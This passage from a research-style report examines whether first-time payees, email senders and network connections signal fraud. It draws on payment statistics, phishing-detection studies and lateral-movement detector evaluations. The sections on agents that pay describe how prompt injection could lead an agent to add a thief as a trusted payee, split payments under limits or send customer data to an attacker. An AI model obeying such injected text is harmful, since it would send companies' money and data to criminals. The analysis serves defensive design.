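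Banks also choose which payments to authenticate. Across all bank transfers, those with strong authentication had more fraud than those without it. EBA and ECB attribute this to banks authenticating larger and riskier transfers, which criminals also prefer, rather than to a failure of authentication. The same selection probably affects the fraud rate for trusted payees, because a bank may still ask for authentication when a payment to one of them looks odd. Any fraud among those payments is then not counted in the trusted-payee rate. That would make the published rate too low, so this bias can't explain why it is high.

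Payments between a customer's own accounts at the same bank also had an above-average fraud rate at times, even though the payer and recipient were the same person. An above-average rate therefore proves little about the risk of unfamiliar payees. The higher rate for these transfers may be because criminals get victims to gather their savings in one account before sending the money on.

The list of trusted payees is also a poor measure of familiarity. A customer can add a payee hours before first paying them, and may never add a landlord she has paid for ten years. Being on the list shows that the customer approved the payee, and scammers try to obtain that approval. A romance scam victim who sends ten payments to a man she believes is her boyfriend has good reason to mark him as trusted.

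Differences in how the fraud is carried out may explain why trusted payees look worse than average for bank transfers and better for remote card payments. In 2024, about 74% of the money lost to fraudulent bank transfers was lost because the criminal manipulated the payer. In card fraud, the criminal issued the payment order himself in more than 90% of cases by value, often with stolen card details. A thief with someone's card number gains little by spending money at a shop the victim has listed, so a payment to a listed shop is more likely to come from the card's owner. The list helps less with bank transfers because a deceived customer can add the criminal to it herself. The card figure is weak evidence, however, because it fell from 0.19% in the second half of 2022 to 0.02% two years later.

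Two other kinds of repeated payment look safer. Bank transfers that skip authentication because they repeat an earlier, authenticated payment had a fraud rate that rounds to zero throughout the period. In Britain, Open Banking finds less fraud in variable recurring payments, which a customer authorises once and which then go to the same payee within agreed limits, than in single immediate payments. Both arrangements restrict the payee and also set in advance how much can leave the account or how often. These limits may partly explain the lower fraud, but rent and regular savings are also less attractive to criminals.

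### Holding payments to new payees

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a mandatory one-hour delay for digital transfers above ₹10,000 to new payees, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud*. The payer's bank would hold the money during the delay, and the rule would mainly cover individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships. India had 2.8 million reported cases of APP fraud in 2025, totalling more than ₹229 billion, according to the article.

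The hour was meant to give people time to intervene. *Summary of RBI’s Discussion Paper on Digital Payments Safeguards* (2026), from the Indian data-protection body DSCI, explains that instant payment systems leave very little time to recover money once a victim has sent it. Criminals also usually rush their victims, and a delay makes that harder. During the hour, the victim might calm down, call her bank or mention the payment to her daughter.

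The threshold was sensible given the figures the RBI used. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost, so the rule could exempt smaller payments and still cover nearly all the losses. But suppose a scammer asks for ₹5,000 first and ₹200,000 the next day. The first payment is too small to be held. If it also makes the payee count as familiar, the second payment isn't held either. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat a payee as new until a payment above the threshold has been through the hold.

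The RBI also considered letting customers whitelist a payee, or a single urgent payment, so that the delay wouldn't apply. This would help a customer paying a hospital deposit late at night, who might otherwise have to wait an hour. But a scammer who has persuaded someone to send money would only have to persuade her to whitelist him first. The European lists of trusted payees have the same weakness.

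The RBI seems to have dropped this proposal. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the mandatory one-hour delay was removed when the RBI published draft rules on 23 November. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026), published a week later, still lists delayed credit among four safeguards the RBI is exploring. The Deccan Chronicle account is probably more current because it describes the draft itself, but the rules are not final.

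The draft's measures apply when a transfer is large or a customer is worried, and no longer depend on whether the payee is new. A customer may name a trusted adult who must approve any transfer above a limit the customer sets. This approval takes the place of a timer, and the bank cancels the transfer if the trusted person doesn't approve it within an hour. The arrangement is voluntary and doesn't cover merchant payments, recurring payments or UPI, India's widely used instant payment system. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) describes the other main measure, a switch that lets customers immediately block further payments out of their account. The rules would apply from July 2027.

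The one-hour hold has not come into force, so its effect on fraud has not been measured. There is some evidence that people would accept one. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of British adults agreed that they were happy to accept slight delays if this kept their payments secure and protected them from fraud. That wording is hard to disagree with, and "slight" could mean a few seconds. In the same survey, 82% put security among their top three considerations when choosing how to pay, and 34% included speed. Neither result shows how people would react to waiting an hour every time they paid somebody new.

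### Comparing the payee's name

Confirmation of Payee, the British name check, tests whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account, not whether she has paid that account before. It can therefore pass an account she has never paid and raise a warning about one she has. Using it with a check for new payees helps because a new account with the wrong name is more suspicious than a new account or a wrong name alone.

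How much a name check can help depends on the type of scam. UK Finance separates *malicious redirection*, in which a criminal diverts money meant for a legitimate payee, from *malicious payee* fraud, in which the victim pays the intended person, who is a scammer. The check may expose redirection because the name on the account is often wrong. But a victim who believes in a scammer's investment fund and has his real account name will see a match and send the money.

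Malicious payees now account for most APP losses, at about £437 million in 2025, up 35% from the year before. Redirection accounted for about £139 million, and its share of APP losses has fallen from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter. Even with a perfect name check, roughly three quarters of the losses would therefore remain.

Redirection made up about 58% of losses from business accounts in 2025, calculated from UK Finance's figures, compared with 19% for personal accounts. Invoice and mandate scams alone cost businesses £28 million, or about £23,000 per case. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a large fraudulent one harder to spot. Name checks and checks on new accounts should therefore be worth more to a company paying its suppliers than to a consumer shopping online.

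National totals can't show whether name checks caused the fall in redirection. Losses from invoice and mandate scams dropped from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases roughly halved. But in the same years banks also introduced warnings and better detection software, and they ran public campaigns. UK Finance thinks messages to consumers probably caused the decline in scams where criminals pose as the police or the victim's bank. Some criminals may also have moved to scams in which the name matches. To isolate the effect of a name check, researchers would have to compare similar payments with and without one.

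### What carries over to agents that pay

All these figures describe payments made by people. Money stolen through agents should also usually go to a new account, because the thief has to name an account from which he can collect it, whether he deceives an accounts clerk or a bookkeeping agent. For a company that wants to know what to expect from an invoice-paying agent, the figures for business accounts, where redirection is the larger problem, are a better starting point than the national totals, which consist largely of online shopping scams.

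An agent that shops for its user is more like those consumers. Purchase scams made up 71% of British cases, and a fake seller will normally be new to the agent. But if the user keeps asking for things she hasn't bought before, many honest sellers will be new too, and the signal would be about as uninformative as it is for a sales agent.

Repeated payments to a fraudster are a risk with agents too, and agents could make the problem worse. A romance scam victim makes about ten payments, typically over a long period. A deceived agent could make ten payments in a minute, or split a large sum into amounts below a threshold if an attacker instructs it to. Limits for an agent should therefore apply to the total sent to a payee since the first payment, not to each payment separately.

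The European figures suggest that it matters who controls the list of known payees. Prompt injection is more like manipulating a payer than stealing a card, because the attacker gets the agent to issue the payment. If the agent can add payees to the list, an attacker can trick it into adding the thief, as happens with deceived customers. A stolen card number doesn't let a thief change the victim's list. To get the same protection against prompt injection as against stolen cards, the company has to prevent the agent from changing the list.

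The fraud rate of one payment in 2,500 doesn't carry over to AI agents, because it depends on who makes payments today and which criminals find it worthwhile to deceive them. Deceiving people also takes some effort each time, whereas an attacker who finds wording that works on one company's agent can try it on every other company that uses the same product. Losses might therefore be rare for months and then come close together, so an average from a quiet period would be a poor guide to later losses.

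A company also can't assume that it will get its money back. Banks returned 64% of the APP losses from personal accounts in 2025 but only 46% of those from business accounts. Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, for payments of up to £85,000. They don't protect larger companies, whether a person or an agent makes the payment.

Of the measures against payment fraud, delays change most in their effect when the payer is an agent rather than a person. An hour's delay gives a frightened customer time to calm down, and the scammer may lose influence over her once she hangs up. An agent has no panic to recover from, and if it is still working from the attacker's text, it may well make the same decision an hour later. Holding its payment is therefore useful only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a call to the supplier on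 a number from the old records or a review by someone who hasn't relied on the same invoice. However, the wait is less disruptive for an agent, since it can process other invoices in the meantime and most suppliers will not notice an hour's delay.

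## What email fraud shows about unfamiliar senders

A new payee appears at the end of a fraud, when the money leaves, but many frauds against companies begin with an email whose sender may also be unfamiliar. *Business email compromise* (BEC) is fraud that uses a false or hijacked business identity in email to obtain money or data. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses rose 10% from 2024, and only investment fraud cost victims more.

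In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri got an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account that belonged to a fraudster. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The FBI recognised the account from the Missouri case. The bank that held it had already frozen it and warned the city's bank in time to recall the wire. The account was presumably new to both victims, but by April the FBI and the receiving bank already knew about it.

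### What is new in each kind of email fraud

BEC emails differ in how much about the sender is unfamiliar:

| What the fraudster does | Sender's name | Sender's address |
|---|---|---|
| Writes as somebody the victim has never dealt with | new | new |
| Puts a known person's name on an unrelated address | known | new |
| Registers a lookalike domain | usually known | new, but resembles a known one |
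| Forges the exact address | known | seems known |
| Hijacks the real account | known | known |

Mail servers can stop many emails that forge a sender's exact domain, because the DKIM and DMARC standards let a domain's owner sign its emails and the receiving server check the signature. These standards don't help against a hijacked account, because its emails carry a valid signature. The only new thing in such an email may be the request, such as a change of bank account. Fraudsters can also combine methods. The gang that diverted a supplier's payments in 2020 first got into the real emails and then wrote from a domain that differed from the real one by one letter.

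The FBI doesn't divide BEC losses by type of sender, so its totals can't show how often a check on senders would have raised a flag. A small split comes from Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*. *Spearphishing* is email written for a particular target to get them to do something dangerous, here to type a password into a fake login page. That isn't BEC in itself, but a stolen password is one way to hijack a mailbox. The researchers worked with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a large American research institute, and identified 19 attacks in which an employee had at least clicked the link:

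| Sender | Attacks | Attacks that got a password |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name and address | 11 | 4 |
| Known name, wrong address | 6 | 3 |
| Hijacked employee account | 2 | 2 |

Of the 19 attacks, 17 came from an unfamiliar address. The other two came from hijacked accounts, and both succeeded. This fits the idea that people trust a colleague's address, but two cases are far too few to prove it. One of the successful attacks was an exercise run by an outside security firm. The study excluded exact forgeries.

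### Why flagging new senders failed

If nearly all attacks come from unfamiliar addresses, flagging every such address would catch nearly all attacks. Ho and colleagues worked out what would happen if the laboratory did this. They used the headers of 372,530,595 emails from March 2013 to January 2017, which included fewer than ten known spearphishing attacks.

The researchers first considered flagging emails from names that had never appeared before. About 40% of all sender names appeared in exactly one email, and over 60% in three or fewer. The check would have raised more than 1.1 million alerts, or about 780 a day, even if it had used hindsight to leave out every new sender who later became a regular correspondent. Without hindsight it would have raised more, because the first email from each of the 3.4 million names in the logs would have triggered an alert. When the security staff looked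 at a random sample of emails from new names, they found conference invitations, mailing list notices, software advertisements and replies from help desks.

The second idea was to flag a known name at a new address. Of the 125,172 names that had sent at least 100 emails each, 52% had used more than one address. The researchers counted 1,347,744 emails from an address the name had never used before, or about 950 a day. A name can appear at a new address for legitimate reasons. People write from home accounts, different people share a name like John Smith, and a charity can use one address for donations and another for help. Comparing domains doesn't solve the problem, because if Alice writes from a new Gmail address, the account may be her own or an impostor's.

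These results are a real example of a strong signal with precision too low to be useful. The 1.1 million alerts amount to only 0.3% of the emails. If the check on new names had caught all 11 attacks by unknown senders, and each attack were one email, it would have flagged 58% of the attacks and 0.3% of the harmless emails, a likelihood ratio of about 200. That is twenty times the ratio in the invented company, but attacks were so rare that only about one alert in 100,000 would have been right.

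### How the laboratory combined weak signals

Ho and colleagues' solution still uses newness, but never on its own. It first discards every email in which nobody clicked a link, because a password thief gains nothing from an email the victim ignores. This leaves only about 2 million of the 372 million emails.

For each click, the system then calculates four numbers. Two describe the website: how many times anyone at the laboratory had visited it before, and how many days passed between the first visit and the email's arrival. The researchers identified each site by its full host name because more than half of the exact web addresses had no earlier visits, and a registered domain can include pages belonging to many unrelated people.

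The other two numbers describe the sender, and they depend on the kind of impostor:

- For an unknown sender, the system counts the days on which the name had sent email before, and does the same for the address. Low counts are suspicious.
- For a known name at a wrong address, it counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together, where a low count is suspicious. It also counts the weeks in which the name had sent email on every weekday. Here a high count is suspicious, because an impostor gains most from a name that people know and trust.
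- For a hijacked account, it looks at emails sent after the employee logged in from an internet address he had never used. It counts his earlier logins from the same city and the number of colleagues who had logged in from there. Low counts are suspicious.

Next comes the ranking, which the researchers call Directed Anomaly Scoring. A click's score is the number of other clicks that it matches or exceeds in suspicion on every feature. If low values are the suspicious ones, this can be written as

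score(E) = number of other clicks F for which Eᵢ ≤ Fᵢ on every feature i

The invented clicks below show how it works for unknown senders.

| Click | Earlier visits to site | Days since first visit | Days name seen | Days address seen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stranger, unknown site | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B: colleague, unknown site | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C: stranger, popular site | 5,000 | 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
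| D: colleague, popular site | 5,000 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Click A is at least as suspicious as each of the others in all four columns, so it scores 3. Click B gets a point only from D. Its website is less familiar than C's, but its sender is more familiar, so neither B nor C gets a point from the other. A conference invitation from an unknown organiser that links to a well-known booking site would look like C and score well below A.

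The security team decides how many alerts it can handle and takes that many from the top of the ranking. No one has to choose a threshold for each feature or supply examples of past attacks. To catch attacks as they happen, the system ranks the past month's clicks every night and keeps a list of the most suspicious ones, as many as the team can handle in 30 days. A new click raises an alert if it is at least as suspicious as at least one click on that list.

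Limited to ten alerts a day, the system caught 17 of the 19 attacks, including two successful ones that the laboratory hadn't known about. The researchers gave three standard anomaly detection methods the same features and the same limit. The best caught four attacks and would have needed 91 alerts a day to catch 17. The standard methods used their alerts on clicks that were odd in only one respect, such as B and C, or odd in a harmless direction, such as a login from a city where the employee had logged in unusually often.

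The result of 17 out of 19 probably overstates how well the system detects attacks. Only seven of the attacks came from the laboratory's incident records. The researchers found the other twelve by checking alerts from earlier versions of the same detector, so the list is less likely to include attacks that this kind of detector misses. The system caught six of the seven attacks from the incident records. The comparison with the standard methods has the same bias, since none of them helped to find the attacks.

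Most alerts were still false. At ten alerts a day, the 1,232-day test produced about 12,300 alerts, of which roughly one in 700 was a spearphishing attack. The laboratory could tolerate this because false alerts took very little time to check. Analysts dismissed 98% of them in about two seconds each from the subject line, sender and link, and one person could review a month's alerts in less than 15 minutes.

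The detector missed one successful attack, which used a page hosted on Dropbox, a file-sharing site with a long history of harmless use at the laboratory. Because the detector requires every feature to look suspicious, an attacker can evade it by making just one look normal. He could also send harmless emails under the false name for several days before the real attack, though somebody might notice. Ho and colleagues suggest that a later version could count one click as more suspicious than another if it is worse on most features instead of all.

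The system used six months of logs, and three months worked equally well. With one month, it missed one more attack, and the median number of daily alerts rose from 7 to 18 because too many senders and sites looked new.

A new sender alone was a poor warning, but it became useful when the email also led someone to a site that almost no one at the laboratory had visited. The study's figures are old, and its system couldn't see visits to encrypted websites, which now make up most of the web. A modern version would have to run on employees' computers or use the host names that encrypted connections still reveal.

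### When the email comes from a real colleague

Checking the sender does little to catch a thief who writes from an employee's own account. For *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Ho, Cidon and colleagues examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent 1,902 phishing emails. Of 69 organisations chosen at random, ten had at least one such attack in those seven months.

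The thieves' behaviour often looked normal in other ways. They sent over 80% of their attacks during the account owner's usual working hours. Some answered recipients who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, then deleted the messages so the owner wouldn't see them.

Since the sender was familiar, the researchers built a detector from other features of the outgoing email: how many people it goes to, how closely that group resembles any group that somebody in the organisation emailed in the past month, whether the text contains phrases common in phishing, and how obscure the linked website is. The resemblance between two groups is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. An email to Ann, Bob and Carl has a resemblance of 2/4, or 0.5, to an earlier one to Ann, Bob and Dina.

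The detector caught 87% of the known attacks in the test data, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails, and 23% of its alerts were correct. It relied most on how obscure the linked website was worldwide (a weight of 0.42 out of 1) and the number of recipients (0.34), followed by how unfamiliar the mix of recipients was (0.17). A feature measuring how rarely the organisation's own employees had linked to the site had a weight of only 0.01, because sites that are obscure worldwide are nearly always rare inside one company too. For websites, a public record of popularity may therefore be a better reference than a company's private log.

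These results are weak evidence about a careful thief who sends one false invoice to one accounts clerk. Employees are more likely to notice and report a mass mailing, and the detector looks for long lists of recipients, so small attacks were less likely to get into the data. Only 40 of the emails contained a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment. Most of the thieves also made little effort to tailor their emails. Only 7% of the attacks used content specific to the victim or the organisation, although the thief had access to the owner's whole mailbox.

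That may have changed since 2018. *AI Goes Phishing*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes a field experiment with 7,700 people in which personalized emails written by AI were three times as effective as generic ones and cost next to nothing. A thief with a hijacked mailbox could now have a model read it and write a fitting message to each contact. Complaints to the FBI don't show much of this yet. In 2025, 135 of the BEC complaints mentioned AI, though victims usually have no way of knowing who or what wrote an email.

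Hijackers can also make their logins look familiar. Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, tried to distinguish hijackers' logins from owners' by looking for new countries, or for a new region together with a new device. In 60 hijacked accounts, this method identified no logins by the hijacker. The researchers examined ten of these accounts, and in six the hijacker had logged in only from states or provinces where the owner normally did. Such logins would weaken the Berkeley system's test for hijacked accounts, which relies on unfamiliar cities.

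A flag that comes a day late could still prevent some of the harm. In a wider sample of 159 hijacked accounts, Shah and colleagues found that the hijacker was active on more than one day in 51% of them, and for a week or longer in over a third.

### Whether first-contact banners change what people do

Some email systems flag unfamiliar senders with a banner, such as Microsoft's safety tip for first-time and infrequent senders. The banner is easy to add, but it only helps if readers change their behaviour. The best available trials test two related kinds of label, a general tag on all email from outside the organisation and an explicit warning on email that a filter considers dangerous.

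*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) compared both kinds at a German university hospital. In May 2024, in a campaign covering about 7,000 accounts, the hospital sent staff a fake email about a cafeteria voucher, with a link to an imitation of its login page. The researchers randomly divided the staff into twelve groups, eleven with some form of protection and one with none, and compared how many people in each group tried to log in.

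| Protection | Fall in login attempts |
|---|---|
| Spam folder or explicit phishing warning | 81–94% |
| Links disabled | 61% |
| EXTERNAL tag in several places at once | 58% |
| EXTERNAL banner in the email | 53% |
| Warning page after the click | 44% |
| EXTERNAL tag in the subject or sender line only | no clear effect |

None of the eleven was a first-contact banner, so no figure in the table measures the effect of one. A first-contact banner is more informative than an EXTERNAL tag because it appears on fewer emails, but it doesn't label the email as dangerous. Its effect is plausibly between that of an EXTERNAL tag and that of a warning that does.

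The hospital's results are also likely to be better than those in everyday use. Each person saw the label on a single test email, and Tolsdorf and colleagues didn't count how often the same labels would appear on harmless emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, also found that email warnings worked well, and its length makes it stronger evidence that the effect can last. In Educause's *Success Outcomes of Using External Sender Email Disclaimers* (2020), a mailing-list discussion, a university administrator reported 41% fewer clicks on targeted phishing after the university introduced external-sender warnings, but this informal comparison at one institution is weak evidence.

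The label's usefulness probably depends heavily on how often it appears. ISACA's *Being Warned* describes an organisation that wrote mostly to outsiders, where roughly 95% of emails carried the label and staff groaned when someone mentioned it. A label on 95% of emails can have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.05, even if every attack carries it, so the staff had good reason to ignore it.

A first-contact banner should be much rarer. At the Berkeley laboratory, fewer than 1% of emails were the first from a given name, though a banner based on each employee's own history would appear more often. The Berkeley ranking could make warnings rarer still. If the laboratory had shown a warning page before each day's ten most suspicious clicks, over 95% of the employees who saw any would have seen fewer than ten in about three and a half years.

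Anti-phishing training may not be a good substitute. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month trial with over 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation and found that the usual forms of training had limited value.

### From who writes in to whom the agent writes

All this evidence comes from people rather than AI agents, and most of it is about who writes to them. A check on an agent's actions instead examines who receives its email, payment or upload. Checks on senders and recipients can give opposite results. If the forged Harlow invoice came from Harlow's real mailbox, it would pass a check for new senders but fail one for new payees. If a stranger's email tricked an agent into deleting a file, a check for new senders would flag the email, but a check for new recipients would miss the deletion because it has no outside recipient.

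The false alarm rates also have different causes. The number of new senders depends on how many strangers write to the company, while the number of new recipients depends on the company's own work. A bookkeeping agent may receive advertisements from hundreds of strangers a month and answer none of them, so a check on its outgoing emails would raise far fewer flags than a check on its incoming ones. A customer service agent replies to nearly everyone who writes, so it would have about as many new recipients as new senders. The 1.1 million alerts at Berkeley are therefore a reasonable guide to how many flags a check on new recipients might raise for a customer service agent, but not for a bookkeeping agent.

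Part of the Berkeley study concerns outgoing contacts, because a click connects an employee's computer to an outside website. The clicked links led to 220,932 different host names over the whole period, so flagging the first click to each would have produced up to 156 alerts a day. The true number would be lower, since employees had already visited some of the sites in other ways. First clicks made up only about 0.7% of the 30 million clicks, but flagging them would still have produced far more than the ten alerts a day that the security team wanted. First contacts with websites would therefore have needed the same help from other signals as first contacts from senders.

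In 102 of the 154 hijacked accounts, Ho and colleagues found that the thief emailed either a wide range of outsiders or people across the owner's organisation. The owner had written to fewer than one in five of these recipients in the previous 30 days, so a check against the owner's recent contacts would have marked most of them as new. A check against the whole organisation's history would have marked many of them as familiar, because 39 of the thieves wrote mainly to the owner's colleagues. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how often employees' ordinary emails go to new recipients.

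An attacker who controls an agent would probably email far fewer people than these thieves did. They wrote to hundreds of people because each email so rarely worked. Among hijackers who took over further accounts, the median was 542 emails to colleagues for each account gained. Someone who has already tricked an agent into sending him the customer list needs only one recipient, his own address. The newness of that address might then help detect the theft, but the number of recipients, one of the strongest clues in the 2018 data, would not.

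## What network intrusions show about first-time connections

A stolen password or a hijacked computer rarely gives an intruder everything he wants. Bowman, Laprade and colleagues describe a typical case in *Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI*. Alice, who works in human resources, falls for a phishing email, and an intruder takes over her computer and account. Her account has few privileges, but it can open her department's file server, where a network administrator named Sally has also logged in. The intruder collects Sally's login details from that server and uses them to log in from Alice's computer to the domain controller, the machine that manages the network's accounts.

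Security teams call this *lateral movement*, which means that an intruder moves from one machine to another inside a network. The intruder uses genuine accounts throughout, so software that looks for known malware may miss the intrusion. But presumably nobody had used Sally's account on Alice's computer to reach the domain controller before, so a check for first-time connections could flag that last step.

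Lateral movement happens between an organisation's own machines, so it is only loosely comparable to an agent paying a stranger. It is still useful evidence because network logs include harmless connections as well as harmful ones, while payment fraud statistics mostly leave out harmless payments.

### Why intruders make new links

A *link* is a pair, such as a user and a computer, that has connected at least once. It is new if the pair doesn't appear in the chosen history. Intruders tend to create new links because they usually start with an ordinary employee's access and want something that employee never uses. They also don't know the network, so they may try many machines to find out what is on them. Metelli and Heard note in *Modelling new edge formation in a computer network through Bayesian variable selection* that a compromised computer tends to connect to many servers it has never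 visited, sometimes because malware on it is trying to spread.

The idea of using first-time connections as a warning is more than ten years old. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, filed a patent on it in 2013. *Using new edges for anomaly detection in computer networks* (2015) describes learning how often each machine normally makes and receives new links, then flagging departures from that pattern. The laboratory's own logs show why the inventors didn't propose flagging every new link.

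### How many new links ordinary work creates

Los Alamos has published anonymised login records for researchers to use. In *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020) used the first 56 days of one set as the history and counted the new links in the following 25-day test period. They looked separately at the computers that users logged in to (destinations) and logged in from (sources).

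| | User to destination | User to source |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the 56-day history | 82,517 | 60,059 |
| Links in the test period | 76,240 | 50,412 |
| New links in the test period | 11,418 | 12,080 |
| Share of links that were new | 15% | 24% |
| New links per day | about 457 | about 483 |

After eight weeks of history, roughly one in seven destination links and one in four source links were still new. The laboratory's security team ran a simulated attack during the test period, but Sanna Passino and colleagues attribute many of each day's new links to normal work. They say flagging every new link would produce far more alerts than anyone could act on.

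These percentages count each link once, however often the pair connects. First-time connections make up a far smaller share of all logins. Suppose an engineer logs in to her usual server 400 times in a month and to a test machine once, for the first time. One of her two links is new (50%), but only one of her 401 logins is (about 0.25%). Automated connections make the difference even larger. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 30 automated links at the file storage company Dropbox together accounted for more than 16 million logins.

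If a check examines every login, its false alarm rate should be calculated per login. But the engineer's new link raises one flag however the rate is calculated. Flags per day is therefore a better measure for comparing two monitoring products, because a maker can report a much lower percentage just by counting every repeated connection.

### Scoring how surprising a new link is

If new links are too common to investigate, a check can rank them by how unusual they are. An accountant's first login to the payroll server is unsurprising, since other accountants use that server every day. The same accountant logging in to a machine that controls laboratory equipment would be much stranger.

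Metelli and Heard (2019) write in *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks* that new links rarely suggest an intruder, so their model uses the existing structure of the network to estimate which new links are likely. When they tried it on real login data, it identified some machines that were known to be compromised. Metelli's thesis, on which this work rests, models both how often new links arise and how similar the users and servers are, so a computer that contacts new servers all day doesn't look suspicious for that reason alone.

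Sanna Passino and colleagues give each possible link a probability:

P(link) = 1 − exp(−rate)

The formula comes from treating the number of connections between a user and a machine as a random count with a Poisson distribution, whose average is the rate. The probability that such a count is zero is exp(−rate), so the probability of at least one connection is whatever remains. The rate itself has two parts:

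rate = sum of (user trait × machine trait) + adjustments for known categories

The traits are 20 numbers for each user and 20 for each machine. The model estimates them from past logins, so users who log in to similar machines get similar numbers. The adjustments use facts the organisation already has, such as job titles and locations. One adjustment might raise the rate for managers who connect to machines in a research lab.

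Here is an invented case with two traits instead of 20. The accountant's traits are 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Payroll server | Laboratory machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine traits | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.01 |
| Products with the accountant's traits | 0.45 + 0.02 | 0 + 0.001 |
| Adjustment for job and location | 0.03 | 0 |
| Rate | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a link | 39% | 0.1% |

Both links are new, so a check that looks only for new links would flag both. The model assigns the first a probability nearly 400 times that of the second, so a reviewer with time for one flag would look at the second, which involves the laboratory machine.

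Sanna Passino and colleagues evaluated the model's predictions using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen link that appeared than to a randomly chosen pair that stayed unconnected. Guessing scores 0.5. For new links, the full model scored 0.95 on both destinations and sources. A popularity model, which uses only how many machines a user connects to and how many users a machine has, scored 0.73 on destinations and 0.70 on sources.

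The known categories barely helped with destinations, because most logins went to a few very popular servers. With sources, the computers users log in from, they raised the score for new links from 0.90 to 0.95, and job title and location were among the most useful. The categories also help with new users, who have no login history. For a newly hired accountant, the model can use her job title and office and fill in average values for everything else. This raised the AUC for links between new users and sources from 0.73 to 0.93.

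### Predicting links is easier than finding intruders

The 0.95 measures how well the model predicts which links will appear, not how well it detects attacks. Intruders can make very ordinary links, and harmless events, such as an employee covering for a sick colleague, can produce very surprising ones. Sanna Passino and colleagues therefore also tested their model on the logins from the simulated attack. Job titles and the other categories improved detection there too, again mostly for sources.

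In *Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models*, Lee, McCormick and colleagues (2019) scored connections between 27,436 Los Alamos computers and looked for small groups of unlikely links, such as one computer contacting three others. Their model would have flagged part of a simulated attack on its first day if the security team had accepted an average of one alert a day. A model based only on popularity would have needed about twice as many alerts. That is a worthwhile reduction, but it comes from a single attack, which the researchers knew about when they did the analysis.

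Attacks are so rare among logins that even a detector that ranks logins very well may raise mostly false alarms. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, kept all 369,569,626 remote logins from the test period of an older Los Alamos dataset. Only 702 of them were labelled malicious, or about 1 in 526,000. Bowman and colleagues reported that their detector caught 85% of malicious logins in this dataset and wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 94. Simple rules and methods that ignored the network's structure at best caught 72% and wrongly flagged 4.4%, a ratio of about 16. Bowman and colleagues tested on a different selection of the logins, but if their rates held for all of them, then by the odds rule only about 1 in 5,600 flagged logins would be malicious, and there would be some 59,000 false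 alarms a day.

Larroche, of the French national cybersecurity agency, re-tested three widely cited detectors on the full set. He reports their AUC and *average precision*, which is precision averaged over every possible share of attacks caught.

| Detector | AUC, originally reported | AUC, re-tested | Average precision, originally reported | Average precision, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 99.8% | 98.4% | 32.3% | 0.09% |
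| Euler | 99.1% | 98.0% | 5.2% | 0.02% |
| Pikachu | 94% | 78.3% | none | 0.00% |

Argus's AUC of 98.4% is still excellent, but it means that, on average, 1.6% of harmless logins rank as more suspicious than a malicious one. Out of 370 million logins, that is nearly 6 million. Its average precision of 0.09% is hundreds of times better than a random ordering would give, but still far too low for a security team to use.

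The original results looked better mainly because the tests left out harmless logins. The Pikachu test dropped many users whose accounts the attackers hadn't taken over, which a real defender can't do because he doesn't know which accounts those are. The Euler and Argus tests kept only logins that used the protocol the attackers used. Anyone buying a check for AI agents should ask which harmless actions the testers removed from its tests, and whether the buyer could remove them too.

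*CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that treats a chain of connections like a sentence and trains a language model to guess the missing machine. Its reported average precision on Los Alamos data is 76%, more than double the previous best. This may be real progress, but Larroche didn't re-test the system, and the 76% is comparable with his 0.09% only if both tests include the same logins.

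Measuring precision login by login makes these detectors look worse than they are, because an analyst who noticed any one of the malicious logins could probably have found the others. All of them belonged to one simulated intrusion, and almost all came from one computer. Sample lines in the Alan Turing Institute's *Comprehensive, multi-source cyber-security events* (2017) show that computer using three accounts to reach three machines within about 36 minutes.

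Catching even a few attack links takes a lot of work, though. An earlier study, *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025), measured what analysts would find if they examined the ten most suspicious links every hour, out of 151,000 in a typical hour. The study's best detector would have shown them about 10% of the attack links, or 18% if each repeated link counted once. Analysts would have to examine 240 links a day, which few security teams could do properly.

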